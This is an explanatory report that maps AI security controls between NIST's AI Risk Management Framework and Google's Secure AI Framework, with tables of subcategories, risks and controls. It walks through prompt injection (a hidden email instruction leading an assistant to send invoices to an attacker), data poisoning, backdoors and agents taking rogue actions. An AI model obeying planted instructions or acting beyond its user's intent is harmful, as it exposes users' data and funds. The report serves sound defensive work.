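# Mapping AI security controls to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Google's Secure AI Framework

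## What the two frameworks are and what a gap analysis does

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) are guides that organisations use to manage the risks of AI systems. The AI RMF is published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards. It covers every kind of AI risk, including unfair lending decisions, physical accidents and security. SAIF is narrower and lists security risks and measures against them. Google based it on how it secures its own AI.

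An organisation that builds or buys a chatbot usually has some security measures already. A common way to find out what is missing is to compare them with a published list. An organisation that uses two lists also needs to know whether work done for one counts towards the other, and which risks neither list covers.

Both frameworks apply to much more than chatbots. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. That definition covers credit-scoring models as well as large language models.

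### Why ordinary software security is not enough

Security staff have to protect AI systems in the same ways as ordinary software, by looking for mistakes in the code, limiting who can log in and installing fixes. But a trained model behaves according to patterns it learned from data, not rules that programmers wrote, and nobody can check those patterns line by line. NIST points out that training data can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and that the complexity of AI systems makes failures hard to detect. Google's *Why SAIF?* gives four examples of risks specific to AI: prompt injection, data poisoning, theft of models and the leaking of sensitive training data.

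Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user or developer. Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email and sends replies. An attacker emails an employee and includes a request to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, written in white letters on a white background. The employee does not see the request, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the email and may send the invoices. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem by passing commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both as one run of text. Training makes models better at telling them apart but does not guarantee that they always will. A password does not help, because the assistant already has permission to read invoices and send mail.

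Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. For example, a mail provider might retrain its spam filter every week on messages that users mark as junk or wanted. A spammer could open several thousand accounts, send advertisements to them and mark those messages as wanted. After a few rounds of retraining, the filter would let the advertisements through to everybody. Reviewing the source code would not reveal the problem, because the code works as intended. The provider would have to check where its training data comes from and limit how much any one group of accounts can contribute.

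Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a model, usually of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A contractor with access to a company's finished models in storage could copy the weights to a private drive. The contractor could then run the model without having paid to train it, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company could not switch the copy off. As with any other theft of files, access limits and logging provide much of the protection. But file permissions don't prevent an attacker from approximating a model from outside by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

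The catalogue of attacks is still growing. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its classification of attacks on AI and the defences against them, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents, AI systems that produce text and also act through tools. An injected sentence that would make a plain chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent delete files or move money.

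### Controls, outcomes and the ways of comparing them

A control is a specific technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. Letting only four named engineers read a model's weights is a control, and so is a rule that a second person must approve any new source of training data. An outcome is a result that a framework sets as a goal without specifying which control should produce it.

The AI RMF consists of outcomes, whereas SAIF names the kind of measure to take. The smallest numbered items in the AI RMF are subcategories. The outcome in one of them, MEASURE 2.7, is essentially that the organisation has evaluated the security and resilience of its AI system and documented the results. The organisation might achieve this by hiring an outside firm to attack the system twice a year, or by having its own staff run automated attacks before each release.

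This difference causes much of the difficulty in comparing the two frameworks. A company that restricts access to its model weights has done something useful, but it hasn't evaluated anything, so the control alone does not achieve MEASURE 2.7. A company can also achieve the outcome as written by testing its system thoroughly and recording that it fails most of the tests, even though the system remains insecure.

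A mapping, also known as a crosswalk, is a table stating which items of one framework correspond to which items of another, and how. The "how" matters. Suppose a row pairs a SAIF control on red teaming (having people attack one's own system to find its weaknesses) with MEASURE 2.7. Red teaming plainly contributes to an evaluation of security. It may contribute little on resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack or recover from one, and somebody still has to write up the results. A careful mapping would record the match as partial, where a careless one would put a tick. (The word has nothing to do with MAP, one of the AI RMF's four functions, under which an organisation works out what an AI system is for and what could go wrong with it.)

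A gap analysis compares what an organisation does, as shown by evidence, with what a framework recommends, whereas a mapping compares two documents. For example, a hospital with a chatbot that books appointments might have a policy that staff review the chat logs every week for signs of prompt injection. If an analyst asks for the records of the last eight reviews and staff can find only two, the hospital can't show that it follows its policy. The analyst records a gap, ideally with the name of someone who will close it and a date for doing so. Google recommends that people in charge of governance do a short version of this exercise, in which they fill in a self-assessment of risks, discuss the resulting report with the technical teams, then audit controls and track progress.

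Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that controls work as intended, and it requires more than a gap analysis. If the hospital also runs a filter against prompt injection, a gap analysis can establish that the filter is switched on, but only testing will show how many attacks get past it.

Organisations combine mappings with gap analyses mainly to save labour. A company that has already collected evidence for its SAIF controls can look up which AI RMF outcomes the same evidence supports, and spend its time on the others. Google encourages this idea, writing that a framework like SAIF can help an organisation "potentially meet forthcoming standards", with the AI RMF as one example. That wording is loose, because the AI RMF was already out when Google introduced SAIF and has no pass mark. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that SAIF's controls will produce some of the AI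 RMF's outcomes. Finding out how many requires an item-by-item mapping.

### Where the AI RMF came from

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF. (Despite its name, the Act is dated 1 January 2021 in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the part of the US Code that contains it.) NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before releasing version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

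NIST meant the framework to suit organisations of every size, in every sector and for every use of AI. This helps to explain why it contains outcomes rather than specific instructions, because an instruction specific enough to be useful to a cloud company would make little sense in a school. It also explains why "secure and resilient" is only one of seven characteristics NIST lists for a trustworthy AI system. The others are validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness.

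Version 1.0 appeared about two months after ChatGPT, too early to cover generative AI in much depth. NIST published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024 to address it. A profile selects and adapts a framework's outcomes for one sector, technology or organisation, and this one covers AI that produces text, images and other content. Rebecca Leung, a compliance consultant who sells templates for risk programmes, counts twelve categories of risk in it. Leung (2026) argues in *NIST AI RMF 1.1* that most organisations using the AI RMF have yet to work the profile into their programmes, but gives no figures. NIST published a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure, on 7 April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

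### Where SAIF came from

Google introduced SAIF in 2023 as a public version of the internal framework it follows to secure its own production and use of AI. It later added a risk map, which lists security risks, where they arise in a system and the controls that address them. In 2025 it extended the framework to agents.

On 16 September 2025, Google donated SAIF's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. The donation includes what is now the CoSAI Risk Map, an open, machine-readable continuation of SAIF's risks and controls, which CoSAI (2025) committed to updating and expanding. There are now two versions, one on Google's site and one maintained by CoSAI, and they can diverge. Anyone who maps SAIF to another framework therefore needs to note which version they used and when.

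The two frameworks' origins affect how far each can be trusted as a checklist. Many people outside NIST could object to drafts of the AI RMF, and the result is broad and rather abstract. SAIF is concrete because it grew out of Google's own practice, but Google trains its own models on its own infrastructure. A small firm that rents a model from a supplier has no weights to guard and no training data to inspect. Google addresses both organisations that create AI and those that only use it, so such a firm has to pick out the part that applies to it.

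Both frameworks are voluntary. NIST does not inspect or fine anyone under the AI RMF, and Google offers SAIF as guidance. A customer can still require either one in a contract, and the law may require the same work as a voluntary outcome. Leung gives the example of bias testing in American banks, which is included in the AI RMF under MEASURE 2.11 but would be required anyway under fair-lending law.

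### The revision of the AI RMF and the new federal name for AI

NIST is rewriting the AI RMF. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026 Leung found that NIST had not yet published a new version. NIST still described the revision as under way on its framework page in June, where it listed no draft, and in a notice at its online resource centre in August. On its AI programme page, updated on 30 September, NIST advertised a draft of a different document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which takes the AI RMF's call for testing and evaluation as a starting point. On this evidence, NIST has not yet published a draft of the revised framework.

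None of the deletions in the Action Plan concerns security. Leung expects the four functions and the subcategories to survive largely unchanged. This is plausible because the instructions are so narrow, but NIST has not published anything that would settle the question. NIST could also make other changes in the same revision, since it describes the AI RMF as a living document. A mapping made now should therefore carry the label "AI RMF 1.0", and the affected rows will need rechecking if NIST renumbers or rewords the subcategories.

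On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers exactly what US law already defined as AI, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

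Readers will see both "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI) for some time. On 20 October NIST renamed its project on Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, but left its earlier publications unchanged. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, yet the first framework it lists is still the "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the same mixture at the State Department and the Department of Energy in December. This makes little difference to a mapping, except that searching NIST's website for "AI" alone can miss the newest drafts, and searching for "SI" alone will miss most of the older documents.

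## Which parts of the NIST framework concern security

The parts of the AI RMF that concern security are scattered through the Core, which contains the framework's outcomes. A security team has to find them before it can compare its controls with the framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), with 19 categories divided into 72 subcategories.

Govern, with 19 subcategories, covers the whole organisation, including its policies, staff and suppliers. The other three functions mostly cover individual systems. Map has 18 subcategories on what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm. Measure has 22 on testing and monitoring, and Manage has 13 on deciding what to do about risks and responding when something goes wrong.

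The email assistant that can read invoices and send mail shows how the functions fit together. Under Govern, the company would make someone responsible for the assistant's security. Under Map, that person would record that the assistant reads messages from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. Under Measure, testers would send it messages with hidden instructions and count how many work. Under Manage, the company might decide that a person must approve every attachment before the assistant sends it. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then Map, but it allows other orders and lets organisations select only some subcategories. It also states that the Core is not a checklist.

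Security is also one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, under the name "secure and resilient". Each characteristic has its own subcategory in Measure, from MEASURE 2.5 (valid and reliable) to MEASURE 2.11 (fair). In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that outsiders can't read its secrets or tamper with it, and it works when people need it. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, or at least "degrade safely and gracefully". Resilience matters even without an attacker, for example when a chatbot's supplier has a power cut. NIST treats resilience as part of security. It also warns that organisations may have to trade the characteristics off against each other, and it counts a highly secure but unfair system as a failure.

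### Seventeen subcategories that bear on security

MEASURE 2.7 is the only subcategory that contains the word "security". Many others still matter to a security team, because an organisation can't protect a system it has lost track of, or recover from an attack without a plan. NIST does not label these, so selecting them involves judgement. The table lists 17 subcategories that bear fairly directly on security. GOVERN 1.7, on retiring systems safely, could reasonably be added, since an abandoned chatbot may still have access to a database. NIST does not prescribe evidence for any of them, so the last column gives examples of what an analyst could ask to see.

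| Subcategory | What the organisation should do | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 | Have a way to inventory its AI systems, with resources that match its risk priorities | A dated list giving each system's owner, model version and known problems |
| GOVERN 4.3 | Have practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and information sharing | A test schedule, an incident form, reports exchanged with other organisations |
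| GOVERN 6.1 | Have policies and procedures for AI risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | Contracts with security terms, completed supplier checks |
| GOVERN 6.2 | Have contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | A fallback plan and notes from a rehearsal |
| MAP 4.1 | Follow and document an approach to mapping the technological and legal risks of components | A list of components with the origin, licence and risks of each |
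| MAP 4.2 | Identify and document internal risk controls for components | A sheet linking each component to its controls and their owners |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitor the behaviour of the system and its components in production | Logs, alert rules, and tickets that show someone acted on the alerts |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluate safety risks regularly and demonstrate that the system is safe, within risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Test results set against written limits, a record of a fail-safe test |
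| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Red-team reports, results of recovery tests |
| MEASURE 2.10 | Examine and document privacy risk | A privacy assessment, results of attempts to extract personal data |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Have the staff, methods and documents to track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | A risk register with entries added after launch |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk | The record of a real response, or of a drill with a surprise scenario |
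| MANAGE 2.4 | Be able to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, with responsibilities assigned | Written criteria for switching off, names of those who may do it, a timed test |
| MANAGE 3.1 | Monitor third-party resources regularly, and apply and document controls | Dated supplier reviews, results of new tests after a supplier's update |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitor pre-trained models used in development as part of normal maintenance | A history of model versions with the tests run on each |
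| MANAGE 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan after deployment that includes user feedback, override, incident response, recovery and change management | The plan, plus the user reports and change records it produced |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Tell the people affected about incidents and errors, and follow documented processes for tracking and recovery | An incident log, copies of notices, reviews held afterwards |

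Six of the 17 (GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2, MAP 4.1 and 4.2, MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2) are largely about components from outside suppliers, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital rents the language model behind its appointment chatbot. The hospital's rules for vetting suppliers come under GOVERN 6.1, and its plan for when the model is unavailable comes under GOVERN 6.2. The risks of this particular model come under MAP 4.1, and the controls the hospital chose for them come under MAP 4.2. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, repeating the security tests gives the hospital evidence for MANAGE 3.1 and arguably MANAGE 3.2. A vetting policy alone would not show that the hospital had repeated the tests.

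The verbs also affect what counts as evidence. Several subcategories require only that something is "in place", which an organisation can often show with documents. MANAGE 2.3 requires that staff have followed procedures when a previously unknown risk appeared, so an organisation that has never faced such a risk can offer only a drill. MEASURE 2.6 has the strictest wording of the 17 subcategories because it requires the organisation to demonstrate that its system is safe, while MEASURE 2.7 does not require it to demonstrate that the system is secure.

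### MEASURE 2.7 and the Playbook

Under MEASURE 2.7, "AI system security and resilience" are "evaluated and documented", but only "as identified in the MAP function". A company that did not record prompt injection as a risk under Map can therefore leave it out of its evaluation and still match the text, so an analyst should read the list of mapped risks before the test report. MEASURE 2.7 also omits the word "regularly", which appears in MEASURE 2.6, although NIST recommends elsewhere in the Core testing systems both before deployment and regularly during operation.

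The NIST Playbook is an online companion to the Core that suggests ways to achieve each outcome. It is voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" (NIST, 2022). Each entry has an explanation, suggested actions, questions that an organisation can answer in its documentation, and references (see the Playbook's *Manage* chapter). NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF, according to a notice on the *Measure* page.

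MEASURE 2.7 has ten suggested actions, according to the copy of the entry on myctrl.tools' third-party reference page, *MEASURE-2.7*. Four are about testing. The organisation sets up security tests and metrics, such as system downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass" (how long testers need to get past a defence). It attacks its own system and checks whether the system can return to normal. It records the range of conditions tested as well as the results, and looks for differences between claimed and actual performance.

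The other six go further than the subcategory. Two concern defences, including authentication, throttling (limiting how fast anyone can send requests) and differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Two cover sharing information on attacks with other organisations, one covers security audits of third parties, and one recommends watermarks to deter people from extracting data and models. An organisation could skip all six and still have evaluated its security. But an evaluation that leads to no new defences is of little use, so a gap analysis should record defences separately from the evaluation, even if under the same number.

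The documentation questions are the part of the Playbook's MEASURE 2.7 entry closest to what an auditor would ask. One is what testing, including adversarial and stress testing, the organisation has done to find errors and limitations. The Playbook has no scoring system, so "none" would be a valid answer, but an organisation that gave it would have no basis for claiming to meet MEASURE 2.7.

### The numbered actions in the Generative AI Profile

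NIST's Generative AI Profile adds its own suggested actions. Its title begins with the framework's name, which can confuse people searching for it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1, is the profile, while AI 100-1 is the framework. Each action has a code that starts with GV, MP, MS or MG, for Govern, Map, Measure or Manage. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under MEASURE 2.7. NIST also tags each action with one or more of the profile's twelve risks.

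One of the twelve risks is "information security". Attackers can use generative AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware or send more convincing phishing emails. They can also target generative AI systems through prompt injection, data poisoning and attempts to steal or alter code, training data and weights. A hospital with a booking chatbot needs to think mainly about protecting the chatbot, while a company that trains a powerful model also has to consider that strangers may use it to attack someone else.

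Six of the nine actions under MEASURE 2.7 are about security in the usual sense:

- MS-2.7-001: assess the likelihood and size of threats such as stolen weights, compromised software dependencies and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).
- MS-2.7-004: choose metrics for how effective the security measures are.
- MS-2.7-006: measure how many recommendations from security checks and incidents the organisation carries out, and how quickly the system improves.
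- MS-2.7-007: use red teaming to test resistance to prompt injection, to data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and to people using the system to attack others.
- MS-2.7-008: verify that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, has not weakened the safety and security controls.
- MS-2.7-009: check regularly that security measures still work.

The suggested measures vary in quality. MS-2.7-006 is easy to audit. If testers made 20 recommendations and the organisation carried out 12, the implementation rate is 60%. One of the metrics suggested in MS-2.7-004, the number of unauthorised access attempts, is much less informative. It can rise because more people are attacking the system or because staff have become better at noticing attacks, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeed.

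The remaining three actions mainly concern content provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and whether anyone has altered it. MS-2.7-003, for instance, recommends surveys of how satisfied users are with AI-generated content and how authentic they think it is, which may reveal nothing about attacks. Provenance is prominent because the working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

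Because of that focus, the profile also has no actions for MAP 4.2, MEASURE 2.4 or MEASURE 3.1, although monitoring a chatbot in production is important for security. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later. Some useful security actions are listed under other subcategories, such as threat modelling (GV-3.2-005) and testing suppliers' components for data poisoning (MG-3.1-002). Searching for the "information security" tag will find those two but not everything, so someone has to read the whole list. For example, MS-2.10-001 lacks the tag, even though it recommends red teaming for model extraction and for membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

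### Three testable statements for a chatbot

An outcome such as MEASURE 2.7 becomes much easier to check once an organisation turns it into statements that could prove false. For the hospital's appointment chatbot, these might be:

1. **Security:** Before each release, testers who did not build the chatbot make at least 300 attempts to see or change another patient's appointment, and none succeeds.
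2. **Resilience:** In a drill within the past six months, staff cut the chatbot off from its model. Patients could book by telephone within ten minutes, and the chatbot returned within four hours without losing or duplicating any bookings.
3. **Documentation:** For any release in the past year, staff can produce a record of the model version, the attacks tried, the results and the name of the person who approved the release.

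The numbers are illustrative but should not be arbitrary. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 failures are fairly good evidence that the true success rate is below 1%, as long as the attempts differ enough to count as independent. Thirty failures would be weak evidence, because they would happen about 74% of the time at the same rate. Even 300 failures are little evidence about kinds of attack the testers didn't think of.

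The hospital would have to decide for itself whether a rate just under 1% is acceptable. Under MAP 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, and limits like these would naturally go in that document. The hospital should set them before testing starts, because staff may otherwise be tempted to choose a limit the chatbot has already met.

The statements about security and resilience are stricter than MEASURE 2.7 because they require good results as well as an evaluation. If testers succeeded twice and the hospital recorded this, it would match NIST's wording but fail its own standard, and a gap analysis should report both.

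### Different controls and the difficulty of auditing

A bank that trains its own fraud-detection model could meet MEASURE 2.7 with hardly any of the hospital's controls. The hospital might rely on booking software that lets the chatbot open only the logged-in patient's records, with a telephone line as a backup. The bank would worry more about criminals who disguise fraudulent payments and employees who copy the model. It might restrict access to the weights and keep the previous version of the model as a fallback. Its testers would submit disguised payments, count how many the model misses, and practise switching to the old version. Both organisations could meet MEASURE 2.7 because each would have evaluated and documented its system's security and resilience.

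NIST intends this flexibility. The AI RMF leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and describes frameworks of this kind as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive". Outcomes suit organisations as different as these two, and they should last longer than a fixed list of controls, which would go out of date as attackers found new methods.

The drawback is that an auditor has no pass mark. An organisation that tried ten obvious attacks and one that tried ten thousand varied ones can both point to a documented evaluation, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether the smaller one is adequate. NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not necessarily help. It pairs MEASURE 2.7 with seven items, on subjects such as roles, development data and impact assessment. The item on verification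 and validation, where one would expect security tests, appears beside MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 but not 2.7. A company that followed the crosswalk to reuse its ISO evidence could end up with policies but no test results for MEASURE 2.7.

The flexibility probably outweighs this drawback in a framework meant to suit every organisation, but only if organisations write their own testable statements. An auditor can then check fairly quickly whether the statements are true. Someone must also judge whether they are strict enough, and the people who built the system are poorly placed to do so. MEASURE 1.3 addresses this by involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

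### Profiles, and the one for critical infrastructure

Profiles reduce how much each organisation has to decide for itself. A use-case profile adapts the framework's outcomes to a particular setting, such as hiring or fair housing, which are NIST's examples. The Generative AI Profile is cross-sectoral, meaning it covers a technology that many industries use. An organisation can also find its gaps by comparing a Current Profile of the outcomes it achieves now with a Target Profile of those it wants. NIST prescribes no template for any of these. Its draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), open for comment until 30 January 2026, belongs to a different framework, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. NIST is developing detailed controls separately, as overlays to its SP 800-53 catalogue.

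*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated April 2026, outlines a planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. The note emphasises a "heightened need for adversarial robustness" at every stage of a system's life, meaning that the system should keep working properly when someone deliberately feeds it misleading input. The profile would also cover old equipment, sites spread over long distances, and systems that must behave predictably and fail safely. The note's examples include plant-monitoring systems hardened against adversarial input and agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits.

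For a water company, this would make MEASURE 2.7 considerably more specific. Suppose an AI system adjusts pumps according to sensor readings. An attacker could falsify the readings so that a tank appears half empty while it overflows. The company would need to test the system with falsified readings and check that it alerts an operator and falls back to a safe pump setting when the readings are implausible. A general evaluation of the company's network security could miss the problems these tests are meant to find. But the concept note only outlines what NIST intends to write. It names no subcategories and contains no numbered actions, so the company cannot map its controls to the note.

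## The risks and controls in Google's framework

Before Google added the risk map, SAIF consisted of six general elements. The guide to the elements, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, advises organisations to:

1. extend existing security measures, such as encryption, to models and training data
2. include AI in their monitoring of threats and their plans for responding to attacks
3. automate defences, while leaving important decisions to people
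4. use consistent tools and controls across the organisation
5. test AI systems and use the results to improve their defences
6. judge the risks of each AI system in the context of the business process it serves.

These are sensible aims, but an auditor would struggle to mark any of them as done. Under the second, Google tells organisations to understand the threats relevant to how they use AI but doesn't suggest a record or test that would show they do. The elements also overlap. Google recommends tracking code and training data under the first, reviewing the models in use under the fourth, and building an inventory of models under the sixth, so a single spreadsheet could serve as evidence for all three. Red teaming, under the fifth, is one of the few recommendations specific enough to check. The risk map supplies much of the missing detail.

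### Twelve components and 15 risks

The risk map divides an AI system into four areas, and Google's *SAIF risk map components* describes 12 components within them:

- Data: the original sources, the filtering and processing of data, and the finished training data.
- Infrastructure: the code and software frameworks, the training and evaluation process, storage, and serving (running the model so that applications can use it).
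- Model: the model itself, the handling of its input and the handling of its output.
- Application: the product that people use, and any agent that carries out tasks for it.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each of 15 risks can enter a system ("introduced"), where people or systems can notice or encounter it ("exposed"), and where an organisation can reduce it ("mitigated"). The table combines these locations with shortened definitions from Google's *Risks*.

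| Risk | What happens | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to change how a model behaves | Anywhere the organisation collects, processes, stores or trains on data | Data processing, training, or the finished model | Data cleaning, access limits and integrity checks |
| Unauthorised training data | A developer trains on data it has no right to use | Data collection, processing and evaluation | Data processing, training, or the model's answers | Data selection, filtering and evaluation |
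| Model source tampering | Someone alters a model's code, dependencies or weights | Code, frameworks and weights | The code, or the model's behaviour | Access limits, inventory and integrity checks |
| Excessive data handling | An organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Unlabelled data sources, storage | Model and storage | Data filtering, automatic archiving or deletion |
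| Model exfiltration | Someone steals a model | Storage and serving | Storage and serving | Storage and serving |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that runs a model | Serving | Serving | Serving |
| Denial of ML service | Someone overloads a model with requests or unusually demanding input | Application, sometimes the model | Application | Input filtering, limits on requests |
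| Model reverse engineering | Someone copies a model by studying its answers | Application | Repeated queries to the model | Limits on requests |
| Insecure integrated component | Attackers exploit a flaw in connected software | Application and agent | Application and agent | Application and agent |
| Prompt injection | A model follows instructions planted in its input | Model | Input handling and model | Input and output handling, training |
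| Model evasion | A slightly altered input causes a wrong answer | Model | Model | Training and evaluation |
| Sensitive data disclosure | A model reveals private data from its training, prompts or chats | Data handling, training and model | Model | Data cleaning, testing, output handling |
| Inferred sensitive data | A model works out private facts that its training data does not contain | Data handling, training and model | Model | Data cleaning, testing, output handling |
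| Insecure model output | An application passes on harmful output without checking it | Model | Model | Output handling |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something that its user did not intend | Agent | Application | Output handling, agent permissions |

A risk is often introduced, noticed and mitigated in different places. For example, a spammer might poison a mail provider's filter through false user reports. The provider might notice while processing the reports, or only later, when the filter lets advertisements through. Google places the mitigation early in development, when the provider can still discard the false reports instead of retraining the filter.

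Some of the risks don't require an attacker. A developer may train a model on unlicensed material, or an agent may email a different Mike from the one the user meant. Inferred sensitive data can also arise by accident, for example if a model guesses someone's political affiliation from the pages they follow. Google treats a correct guess as a privacy incident and a wrong one as a factual error.

### The 24 controls and who carries them out

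Google divides the controls between model creators, who train or tune models, and model consumers, who use models to build applications. One organisation can be both. A hospital that rents a language model for its chatbot is a consumer, and it also becomes a creator if it tunes the model on its own letters.

The risks and roles in the next table come from Google's *Controls*. The six groups are those used in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a paper by Curry and Beanish for Google's cloud customers.

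| Group | Control | Risks it answers | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training Data Management | Inferred sensitive data, unauthorised training data | Creator |
| Data | Training Data Sanitization | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data | Creator |
| Data | Privacy Enhancing Technologies | Sensitive data disclosure | Creator |
| Data | User Data Management | Sensitive data disclosure, excessive data handling | Both |
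| Infrastructure | Model and Data Inventory Management | Data poisoning, source tampering, exfiltration | Creator, and consumer if storing models |
| Infrastructure | Model and Data Access Controls | Data poisoning, source tampering, exfiltration | Creator, and consumer if storing models |
| Infrastructure | Model and Data Integrity Management | Data poisoning, source tampering | Creator, and consumer if storing models |
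| Infrastructure | Secure-by-Default ML Tooling | Data poisoning, source tampering, exfiltration, deployment tampering | Creator, and consumer if storing models |
| Model | Input Validation and Sanitization | Prompt injection | Both |
| Model | Output Validation and Sanitization | Prompt injection, rogue actions, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data, insecure output | Both |
| Model | Adversarial Training and Testing | Evasion, prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data, insecure output | Both |
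| Application | Application Access Management | Denial of service, reverse engineering | Consumer |
| Application | User Transparency and Controls | Sensitive data disclosure, excessive data handling | Consumer |
| Application | Agent Permissions | Insecure integrated component, sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions | Consumer |
| Application | Agent User Control | Sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions | Consumer |
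| Application | Agent Observability | Sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions | Consumer |
| Assurance | Red Teaming, Vulnerability Management, Threat Detection, Incident Response Management | All | Both |
| Governance | Product Governance, Risk Governance, Internal Policies and Education | All | Both |
| Governance | User Policies and Education | Varies | Consumer |

A hospital that uses a model on its supplier's servers and stores no models itself has 17 of the 24 controls to consider. A company that trains models but offers no application has 18.

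Five risks have only one specific control each: deployment tampering, denial of service, reverse engineering, insecure integrated components and evasion. If that control fails, the organisation has to rely on its general assurance and governance measures. Sensitive data disclosure has eight specific controls.

Google's documents are inconsistent in places. Curry and Beanish link output validation to insecure output, and the table includes that link, but it is missing from Google's control list. More seriously, Google assigns excessive data handling only to creators in its list of risks, although consumers can carry out both of the controls for it. A hospital that looked only at the risks assigned to consumers would miss this one, which its own chat logs create, so it would do better to start from the controls.

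### Data and infrastructure controls

The Training Data Management control concerns whether an organisation has permission to train a model on the data it holds. A hospital, for example, may lawfully hold patients' letters without being allowed to train a model on them. Curry and Beanish recommend access rules for each dataset, a catalogue of the organisation's data, and saved versions that let staff trace each model to the data that produced it.

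Training Data Sanitization removes poisoned or sensitive records. Automatic checks can raise an alert when the data changes suddenly, for example when the share of messages marked as wanted jumps. These checks might catch a spammer who uses several thousand accounts to mark spam as wanted. They would probably miss someone who plants a handful of records to create a backdoor, because so few records would barely change the averages.

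Privacy Enhancing Technologies reduce how much personal data a model can learn and later reveal. They include differential privacy and federated learning. With federated learning, several hospitals could train a joint model without pooling their records. Each hospital would train a copy on its own computers and send back only the changes to the model. User Data Management covers prompts and logs, which the organisation should use only as users have agreed. It is the only data control that also applies to consumers.

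The infrastructure controls protect models and data from theft and tampering. An inventory lists what the organisation has to protect, and access controls limit who can read or change it. Curry and Beanish suggest adding a network perimeter that blocks transfers to unapproved services. This might stop a contractor who has permission to open a company's model weights from copying them to a private account.

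Integrity controls detect changes, commonly by computing a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. Staff record the hash of an approved model and compare it with the hash of the file they are about to deploy. CRC32C, one of the two hashes that Curry and Beanish mention for Google's storage, catches accidental damage, but an attacker can construct an altered file with the same hash. Curry and Beanish also recommend allowing only software with a trusted digital signature to run, which is a stronger defence. Neither method shows that the original was safe, so a model trained on poisoned data could pass both.

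Secure-by-Default ML Tooling means choosing software and hardware whose default settings are safe. Google's example is TorchServe, a tool for serving models, which had flaws that could let attackers run their own code. A company could lose control of its model through such a flaw even if it fully protected the model's weights.

### Model and application controls

Input Validation and Sanitization blocks hostile input before it reaches the model. Curry and Beanish suggest using a commercial filter or a second, faster model that flags malicious prompts. The second model adds protection but is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Output Validation and Sanitization checks the answer before a person or program receives it. It can block a dangerous link or a patient's address even if the attack that produced it went undetected.

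In Adversarial Training and Testing, testers attack the model and developers train it to resist the attacks that worked. A consumer renting a model can test it but usually has to leave the training to the supplier.

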